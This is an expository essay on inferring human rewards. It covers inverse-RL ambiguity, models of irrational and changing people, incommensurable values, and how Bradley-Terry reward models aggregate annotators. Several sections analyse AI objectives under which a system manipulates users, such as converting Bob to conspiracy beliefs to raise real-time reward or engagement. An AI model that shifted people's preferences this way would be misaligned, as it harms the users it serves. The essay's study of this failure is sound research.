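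A perfectly rational person reveals less than someone who follows the Boltzmann rule. The rational person always goes to the café, so the machine can't infer whether they prefer the park to staying at home, or what to suggest when the café is closed. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule sometimes goes to the park and less often stays at home, and these lapses reveal the rest of the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour reveals the whole ranking of policies only in special cases. Optimal behaviour may not even reveal all the best policies. For example, someone who likes the café and the park equally, but goes to the café out of habit, behaves just like someone who prefers the café.

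A better algorithm cannot remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards that produce the same behaviour also give the data the same distribution, so no estimator can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on potential shaping to more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

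### When the environment changes

Engineers often infer a reward, instead of just copying behaviour, so that a machine can cope with new situations. Ambiguity about the reward also does harm in those situations.

Suppose the machine learns the shaped reward and then plans for someone less patient, with a discount of 0.5. Under the original reward, the café is worth 5 and the park 3. Under the shaped reward, the café is still worth 5 but the park is worth 18 − 7 = 11, so the machine recommends the park. A smaller change in the discount can have the same effect if the potential is larger. With a potential of 1,000, the shaped reward is 900 for the walk and −994 for the bench. At a discount of 0.9 the park is still worth 5.4, but at 0.89 it is worth 15.3, more than the café's 8.9.

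A change in the weather causes a similar problem. If the sun shines 60 per cent of the time, the reward of 106 in sunshine and −94 in rain averages 26, so the machine will prefer the bench to the cake. But if the person doesn't mind the weather, the bench is still worth 6 to them.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies alike, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, under each of the standard behavioural models, the rewards that fit a person's behaviour in one environment always include two that differ by 1 in another. This holds however slightly the discount or the workings of the world have changed, provided that actions have some effect on what happens.

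These are worst cases, and a potential of 1,000 for a park is absurd, but a machine needs some basis for rejecting it. Skalse and Abate show that if the data can't separate rewards that call for different policies, no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit can guarantee a correct choice. The designer can do better by excluding some rewards from the start. For example, if the designer correctly assumes that the true reward is given for only one kind of step, the ambiguity from potential shaping disappears. Watching people in several environments also helps. For example, the two rewards for the bench predict different choices in a dry month and a wet one.

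Statisticians often deal with the ambiguity by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to define one reward as the target of estimation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from the whole set of rewards that fit several imperfect demonstrators. Because this set includes useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere, the paper selects the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that the designer knows, or assumes, to be much worse. Such a convention lets researchers prove that estimates converge, but they converge on the reward that the convention selects, which may not be the person's own.

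### The person who always takes the cake

So far the machine has been given a model of how the person's reward leads to their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine is given the person's whole policy and has to infer both p and R from it.

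Take someone who always eats cake when they could leave it. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for eating the cake | Reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the reward | Anything, such as 0 | Anything, such as 0 |

A machine that acts on the first explanation will serve cake, and one that acts on the second will take it away, but the third doesn't determine what the machine should do.

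More cake does not help. Suppose the machine thinks the person is equally likely to like or dislike cake and, independently, gives the rational planner a probability of 0.9 and the anti-rational one 0.1. After one slice, its belief that the person likes cake is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

After a thousand slices, the probability is still 0.9, the designer's initial confidence that the person is rational, because both remaining explanations predict every slice with certainty. Asking the person wouldn't help either, since an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner that wanted to tell the truth would say the opposite.

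The machine in the tea example avoided this problem only because its designer assumed that beta was positive. The Boltzmann rule depends on beta multiplied by the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. If the designer had assumed that beta was −1, each cup of tea would have been evidence that the person preferred coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Unlike the ambiguity about the weather, this ambiguity can remain even after the machine has watched the person in every environment. They also adapt a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, without assumptions about the planner, some reward function makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible loss, whatever the machine does. In the cake example, serving the cake loses 1 if the person dislikes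 it, and removing it loses 1 if they like it. The safest plan is to toss a coin, which loses 0.5 on average in either case.

### Why simplicity does not help

When rival explanations fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out an anti-rational cake eater, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

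A program for the anti-rational pair is only two minus signs longer than a program for the rational pair, with one sign for the planner and one for the reward. Preferring the simpler program therefore barely helps to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

The indifferent planner, paired with any simple reward, is close to the shortest possible explanation of a person's behaviour. Suppose the shortest program for everything the person would do is 1,000 bits long. A planner and reward that reproduce this behaviour can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward is itself a program for the behaviour. The indifferent pair needs only those 1,000 bits and a short instruction to ignore the reward. Another pair is also near the minimum. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This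 pair treats even accidents, such as spilling tea, as what the person wanted.

A sensible explanation has to separate what people want from what they do by mistake, and this probably takes more information. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would have to state how large this effect is for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Researchers found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

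This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless pairs are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but they only argue that the sensible pair is more complex. They note that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the problem. The conjecture concerns a person's whole policy. For a single choice about cake, "likes cake and acts on it" is about as simple as any other explanation.

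Even a weak assumption makes this result less restrictive. If people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, which hardly anybody would dispute, the anti-rational explanation fails. It is harder to infer the reward of a dieter who eats cake every evening and wishes they hadn't. To decide whether their reward favours the cake or the diet, we have to decide which of their actions are lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, since observation alone can't supply them, and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. They take people's frequent agreement about one another's irrationality as evidence that people already share such assumptions.

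The two explanations of the request for more heroin also assume different planners, a rational one and one that the drug has taken over.

### Models of people that are slightly wrong

In practice, designers choose a behavioural model and accept that it is imperfect. Skalse and Abate ask how imperfect it can be before the machine learns the wrong reward.

Whether behaviour can identify a hidden reward depends on what the designer needs. Suppose someone likes tea best, then juice, then coffee, but the coffee stands nearest, so they take tea 60 per cent of the time, coffee 30 per cent and juice 10 per cent. A machine that assumes the Boltzmann rule will correctly serve tea, but will offer coffee when the tea runs out. Skalse and Abate prove this in general. If the designer needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates any behaviour in which people take every action at least sometimes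 and the best ones most often. If the designer needs the whole ranking, it tolerates only a wrong value of beta. For example, a machine that sees someone take tea 73 per cent of the time, and assumes beta is 2 when it is really 1, will estimate that tea is better than coffee by 0.5 instead of 1, but will still rank tea first. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount. Suppose a biscuit is worth 6 to someone and a cake 10, and waiting an hour halves the value of anything. They will take a biscuit now over a cake in an hour, which is worth only 5. A machine that assumes they hardly discount the future will conclude that they like biscuits at least about as much as cake, and may serve a biscuit when it could serve either at once. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount is even slightly wrong, no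 guarantee better than 0.5 is possible on the scale from 0 to 1. The same is true if the machine is wrong about how the person's actions affect the world. This is worrying because researchers often choose the discount fairly arbitrarily. The standard models also discount by a constant factor per step, whereas psychologists have found that people's discounting fits a different curve.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking under any continuous behavioural model, one in which small changes to the reward cause small changes in behaviour. This result seems less serious. If someone takes tea 501 times and coffee 499 times, switching two of those choices from tea to coffee would reverse the machine's conclusion, but a person so close to indifferent loses very little if the machine is wrong.

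The theorems describe what can go wrong even with unlimited data, but do not estimate how often it does. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. More realistic models therefore seem worth building, even though they do not guarantee that the inferred reward is correct.

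Some researchers have tried to learn people's biases along with their rewards. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, but their approach requires the designer to list the possible biases beforehand. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model itself from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, and met significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. By their own theorem, the starting point matters because without it the method would have no basis for choosing a biased planner with the right reward over an anti-rational planner with the opposite one.

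### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone might watch films of every kind before deciding they prefer thrillers, while a recommendation system tries to learn their taste from what they watch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this situation with a learner, who sees the reward from each choice, and a predictor, who sees only the choices. After each round, the predictor must estimate the learner's reward function.

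One version of the model assumes only that the learner has vanishing regret, meaning that their average shortfall per round against the best fixed choice approaches zero. Suppose the learner can have cake or salad and takes cake in every round. They have no regret whether cake is worth 1 and salad 0, or both are worth 0.5. These two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, so whatever the predictor guesses, its average error must be at least 0.35 under one of them, even after a million rounds. The paper concludes that no algorithm can guarantee recovery of the reward from such a learner.

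The predictor can still keep track of the best choice by guessing, in each round, a reward of 1 for whatever the learner chose last and 0 for everything else. A machine that acts on these guesses copies the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is therefore at most 1 more than the learner's. If the learner's regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, the machine's is at most 101. This would be enough for a system that recommends the viewer's favourite kind of film, but not for one that has to choose a substitute.

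The result changes if the learner follows the Boltzmann rule and their own estimates approach the true reward quickly enough. The predictor can then count how often the learner takes each option and work backwards. Someone who takes tea 73 per cent of the time and coffee 27 per cent must, with beta at 1, value tea more by

$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero under conditions that include the learner continuing to try every option often enough. The predictor must also know beta and the sum of the rewards, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards. The learner's continuing mistakes provide information that the cake eater's consistent choices did not. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this is a doubtful model of human limitations, since an exact Boltzmann chooser must know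 the value of every option perfectly.

### A reward that behaviour cannot reveal

In all these cases, designers have to assume something the data can't settle, such as the sign of beta, the discount, or how a learner makes mistakes. Two designers can therefore watch the same dieter for a year and, without misreading the data, build one machine that buys cake and another that hides it. Someone who holds the procedure view will conclude that designers should study these assumptions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, makes a similar point about routes and daily activities. Two methods can produce the same policy but give its reward different meanings, and a reward learnt from incomplete data may reflect a traveller's beliefs or constraints. For example, a road that somebody avoids because they think it is closed will look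 like a road they dislike.

A hidden reward can exist even if behaviour can't identify it. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward into the program, but an observer of behaviour still can't distinguish it from versions altered by potential shaping. There may also be evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet against Bob, who seems very confident. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that he will. These opposite rewards lead to the same call, but an observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which is hers. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which signals represent the cards and which represent Bob, which would need further assumptions.

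Someone who believes in a hidden reward can also reply that the machine doesn't need to find the exact function, because any reward that fits the behaviour will do if they all lead to the same best policies. This is a good answer to potential shaping in a familiar environment, where a machine with the shaped reward still sends the person to the café. It works less well when the environment changes, and it fails for the cake eater, because the rewards that fit lead to opposite actions.

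The results therefore don't settle whether people have a true reward, but they give a designer good reason to examine the learning procedure first. The idea of a true reward is still useful for doing so. Skalse and Abate's theorems compare the learnt reward with the true one for every reward a person might have, so a designer can apply them without believing that the person has a true reward. A designer can also simulate a dieter who values the diet but lapses every evening, and check whether the procedure recovers that preference or learns to buy more cake.

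## Reward inference when a person's preferences change

People can change what they want without making a mistake. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The dieter who ate cake every evening regretted it each time, so we could call the cake a lapse, but Alice may have meant both instructions.

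The hidden-reward view holds that a person's reward is fixed before the machine acts, and most work on assistance games assumes this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents an algorithm for games with about 10^400 possible goals, but the person's goal is still drawn at random once, at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in current practice, where engineers either adopt one set of values as a permanent target or personalise an assistant to whatever its user seems to want now.

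*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, hunger and the act of choosing. After people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. Asking people what they want can also affect what they want, so a machine that only asks questions may still change the preferences it is meant to measure.

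### A decision process with a changing person

Carroll and colleagues model such people with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. The cognitive state changes along with the state of the world, s:

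$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The AI's action, a, appears on the right, so the AI can affect what the person will want next. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. For example, while Alice is on her diet, she has a view about the fast food she might order next month.

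A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when θ's reward function scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. More data would not remove this ambiguity, because it exists even when the designer knows every one of the person's reward functions and how the AI's actions would change them.

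### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
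| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob in his natural state wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he wants the AI always to show it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

One apparently reasonable objective is to score each step by what Bob thinks at that step and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

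$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

H is the horizon, the number of steps the AI takes into account. If Bob starts in his natural state and the AI leaves him alone, the total is 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, 20 to 0. Converting him scores higher over three steps, 100 to 30, and over ten steps, 800 to 100. The paper compares this objective to that of recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

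A shorter horizon would protect Bob but might harm other users. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session seems to plan only one choice ahead, but it will converge on the best long-run policy if engineers keep retraining its predictions on the results and the predictions are accurate enough.

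Alternatively, the AI could score every step by Bob's initial reward function. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. If he starts as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returns to his natural state, it makes him a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his reward function again later might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

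This objective can also push people away from their initial state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximises his initial reward will persuade him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry after he comes to dislike it, when his new reward function gives −10 per step.

### Eight objectives

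The paper compares eight objectives. They differ in which version of the person scores each step, and some also restrict what the AI may do. The third column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the AI looks at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Converts him | Favours changing people so that they score higher |
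| Final | The person as they are at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the initial state, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Also makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how they would have changed | Leaves him alone | Rules out even welcome influence |
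| Myopic | The person at that step, with later steps ignored | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Someone has to select it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD permits a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. From these policies, it selects one for which any permitted alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, and Carroll and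 colleagues acknowledge this weakness themselves.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence we wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. They used tiny examples and decided for themselves which results were undesirable. One bad case is enough to show that an objective doesn't always work, but not how often it would fail with real users.

We can also read these objectives as learning procedures. The real-time and final objectives are riggable, because the AI's actions affect which reward function the procedure returns. The initial objective is uninfluenceable, because the AI can't change the preferences Bob started with. The natural-shifts objective is the counterfactual repair that Armstrong and colleagues proposed, with inaction as the default policy. The initial and natural-shifts objectives both pass the check Armstrong would make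 first, but an AI optimizing either one would still turn Derek into an unhappy poet.

### Putting the changes inside one larger reward

Someone who holds the hidden-reward view can reply that Bob's reward never changes, because his cognitive state is part of the state of the world and one fixed function scores complete histories, including the changes in Bob. We already describe hunger this way when we say that a person always values eating when hungry.

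Carroll and colleagues prove that such a function always exists once the designer has chosen an objective that scores whole histories. The proof puts the full history into the state, gives no reward until the last step, and then gives whatever score the objective assigns to that history. The result is an ordinary decision process with a single reward function and the same optimal policies. But the proof works for any objective, so it doesn't help the designer choose one. Over three steps, for example, three of the objectives give Bob's histories these scores:

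| Fixed reward function | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |
| Initial | 30 | −300 |

All three are fixed functions of the same histories and use the same facts about what Bob would think in each state. They give different answers about whether to convert him because they use different versions of Bob to score the steps, so someone still has to decide which versions' judgements count.

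The real-time row uses Bob's current opinion at every step, so it adds one version's scores to another's, and the total depends on where each version's zero is. Suppose we subtract 100 from both of the believer's scores, so that inaction is worth −200 to him and conspiracy theories 0. He would make the same choices, since the gap between his two options is still 200. But converting Bob would now lose 100 at the first step and gain nothing afterwards, so the AI would leave him alone at every horizon. A designer could not tell from Bob's choices which set of numbers is right.

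Another example in the paper shows that the real-time objective can favor actions that every version of a person would reject. Under the person's initial reward function, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0. Under the one they have after being influenced, inaction is worth 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, inaction has a real-time score of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Yet inaction scores higher when either reward function is applied to all three steps: 15 to 5 under the first and 75 to 65 under the second. The agent accepts a loss under every candidate reward, as does the child who gives up reward to ask its mother a question when it already knows the answer.

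A defender of the real-time objective could say that if the scores are correct, the influenced person is better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can compare and add scores across different versions of a person, which philosophers dispute. They also consider the argument that if Bob truly minded being converted, his initial score would be low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two versions of him could keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other forever.

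Kanwal and Tran combine a hidden reward with explicit rules about influence. They assume a person has a true level of well-being over a whole history, which the machine can only estimate, and they limit how the machine may change the person while pursuing that well-being. One limit is that the person must not be too dissatisfied with the history when they look back from their final state. Bob the believer would be perfectly satisfied, so this rule wouldn't protect him. Other limits, such as those on manipulation and false belief, would have to protect him, and a designer would have to set them.

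### Changes that nobody causes

The hidden-reward view can also let preferences change while assuming that the machine doesn't affect how they change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do this in their repeated assistance games by fixing every round's preference before play begins. This is a reasonable model of someone who wants hot drinks in winter and cold ones in summer.

The paper proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary for its guarantees. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, the human can send one of nine signals, and the pair score a point whenever the assistant correctly identifies the preference. With hindsight, they could ignore the rarest preference and give each of the others its own signal, which would score in at least 90 per cent of rounds. Now suppose an opponent who has seen the earlier rounds chooses each new preference. To identify a preference more than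 half the time, the assistant must read some signal as that preference more than half the time. It can read each signal this way for only one preference, so there is always at least one preference that it identifies no more than half the time, and the opponent chooses that one. The pair then score in at most half the rounds on average, which is at least 40 percentage points below the hindsight strategy, however many rounds they play.

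This opponent makes preferences harder to serve, whereas the AI in Bob's example makes them easier to serve. Assistance regret wouldn't detect that, because it scores each round by that round's preference, as the real-time objective does. Suppose an assistant converts Bob in the first round and shows him conspiracy theories in every later round. The best policies in hindsight, given the preferences Bob actually had, would have left him alone in the first round and then shown him conspiracy theories too. The total shortfall is therefore 110, however many rounds follow, and the average per round shrinks towards zero, so by this measure the assistant has learned well. Fixing the preferences in advance excludes this case only by assuming that nobody can convert Bob.

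Methods for tracking a changing reward often make a similar assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses how well an algorithm can track a reward that jumps at random through a process the algorithm doesn't control. Even then, the data may fit several explanations. Someone who takes tea for three days and then coffee for three may have changed their taste once, or every morning. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces this ambiguity by adding assumptions, such as that rewards rarely switch. Wentworth and Lorell's preference for the shortest description of a person's rewards also reduces it.

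### Values with no common measure

The hidden-reward view may be wrong even if a person's preferences never change. A utility function, like a reward function, assigns a number to each outcome, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that if Berlin is right, no single function can represent what people value, and the true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist.

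Options with no common measure are different from options of equal value. If someone valued comfort now and a year of good health at eighty exactly equally, adding ten pounds to the comfort would make them prefer it. Many people would find the choice just as hard with the ten pounds as without.

In an assistance game, the machine can be unsure which utility function a person has, but as Spizzirri points out, it can't be unsure whether the person has one. Its posterior will therefore favour some function whatever the person does. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that when people have no preference between two options, their choices can't reveal one. Benavoli and colleagues add that people who supply data for aligning AI systems generally have to choose, and can't answer that the options are not comparable.

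Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but give the person several utility functions, so each outcome has several scores instead of one. One outcome is clearly better only if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. This preserves much of the hidden-reward view, since the machine can still learn about a fixed set of functions. Spizzirri accepts that such a model can represent plural values but argues that it only postpones the problem. When neither option is clearly better, the machine must still weigh the scores against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person every time.

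If neither comfort nor health is better, a person who chooses between them by tossing a coin does nothing wrong, and neither does a machine. But a series of arbitrary choices can leave the person worse off. A machine could swap comfort plus ten pounds for health, and then health for comfort alone. Each swap is permissible, yet the person ends up ten pounds poorer. The designer therefore needs a rule that covers the whole series, and the person's values don't fully determine that rule.

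The objection depends on Berlin's claim, which is influential but disputed, and a single utility function may still be adequate for choosing dinner. The objection also creates difficulties for the procedure view. Spizzirri considers the proposal that values are whatever a rational procedure would construct, so a designer could encode the procedure instead of the values. Philosophers disagree about which procedure that is, and the disagreement can't be settled with data about behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that even when people trade one value against another, a utility function represents the result but not people's reasons for it. A designer needs those reasons to judge whether the trade-off should still hold after the person has changed.

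### Discovering a reward or defining one

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, at a given time, as the output of a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique applied to that person in their current cognitive state. Under this procedure view, whether a person's reward has changed depends on the technique. Somebody who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one. A technique that takes fullness into account will return the same reward as before the meal, and one that doesn't will return a different one.

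According to the paper, a person probably has no single true reward that holds across all their states, and we couldn't find it if they did. We would need either a perfect model of how people's biases and changes affect their feedback, or a way to put the person into an ideal, fully informed state and ask them, and neither seems achievable.

Another example makes it hard to see the choice of objective as a discovery. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has energy. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, with the tired Diana in place of the natural Bob and the energetic Diana in place of the believer. Many people would nudge Diana but not convert Bob, and no objective that uses only these numbers can produce both choices.

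Facts missing from the numbers might distinguish the two cases, for instance that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description could separate the cases, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. Separating them also requires a principle. Bob the believer can accept that his beliefs came from the AI and still want more conspiracy theories. To discount his judgement for that reason, someone has to decide that beliefs acquired this way don't count. The designer of the machine that could force heroin on its owner had to make a similar decision about requests made under the drug's influence.

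Choosing among the eight objectives therefore mostly means defining a reward. A designer can discover what each version of a person would want and how the AI would change them, and can be wrong about both. These facts may be enough to settle the choice when every version agrees, as Taylor's do about being stuck, but not when the versions disagree. If there are moral truths about whose judgement should count, a designer could be wrong about those too, but could not learn them from Bob's behaviour, which the example specifies in full.

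People's wishes about changes in their own preferences can help. Alice expressed such a wish in her first instruction, when she asked the assistant to side with her against her later self. But her second instruction withdrew it, so these wishes can change too. Even with a complete record of what Alice wanted on each day, the assistant's designer would have to decide which instruction the assistant should follow.

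## What a reward model fitted to many people's judgements represents

Alice gave both instructions herself, but a company that trains a language model collects judgements from many people, who often disagree, and usually fits a single reward function to all of them. On the hidden-reward view, this function should estimate something that existed before the company asked for judgements. On the procedure view, the function is the output of a rule for combining the judgements, and the designer should find out what that rule is.

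### The Bradley-Terry fit

The company shows a prompt and two responses to an annotator, someone it pays to judge outputs, and the annotator picks the better one. Engineers then take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give chosen responses higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z:

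$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule from the tea example, with two options and beta = 1. Training fits the reward r that makes the annotators' choices most probable. If 73 per cent of them prefer y to z, the best-fitting reward is about one point higher for y than for z. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as inferring a latent reward from noisy comparisons.

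The formula has no term for which annotator is judging, so it treats the choice of the 27 per cent who preferred z as a slip that any annotator might have made. This is reasonable if z contains an arithmetic mistake that some annotators missed. But if y is tactful and z is blunt, the 27 per cent may like bluntness.

### A ranking that nobody holds

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. They prove that with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited,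 every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each option any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any option's score makes no difference to how well the model fits, which requires for every option y that

$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}} = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

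The left-hand side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for y against the other options, and the right-hand side is the sum of y's actual win rates against them. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Each annotator answers every comparison according to their own ranking.

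| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C. But A's average win rate is 0.6, while B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and C's is 0.2, so the fitted model ranks B first. If A has a reward of 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The model predicts each option's average win rate correctly but gets the win rate in every individual comparison wrong, and more data would not change this.

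No annotator ranks the responses B, A, C, so this cannot be the hidden reward of any one of them. It might be an estimate of their average reward, but the comparisons fit more than one average:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: the 60 per cent | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First population: the 40 per cent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.94** | **0.2** |
| Second population: the 60 per cent | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
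| Second population: the 40 per cent | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.92** | **0.46** | **0.36** |

Both populations make the same choices, so the fit puts B first in both, but B has the highest average reward only in the first. The fit is wrong about the second even though the majority there prefers the option with the higher average reward in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can fail in this way, and that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always recover the order of the average rewards. The fit does recover that order if the differences between annotators act like independent random noise of the same kind for every option.

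Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The fitted reward therefore discourages the assistant from mentioning the grant. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money. They add that giving full weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, because some people with extreme preferences want terrible things.

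The fit estimates a definite quantity, the average win rate. This depends on both the group of people and the options that somebody chose to show them, so it is hard to call it a reward that anybody had beforehand.

### Changing the result without changing anyone's mind

When several annotators judge the same pair, engineers may tidy the data by recording only the majority's choice before they fit the reward. This can reverse the result. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that many prominent systems are built this way, and that the step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first.

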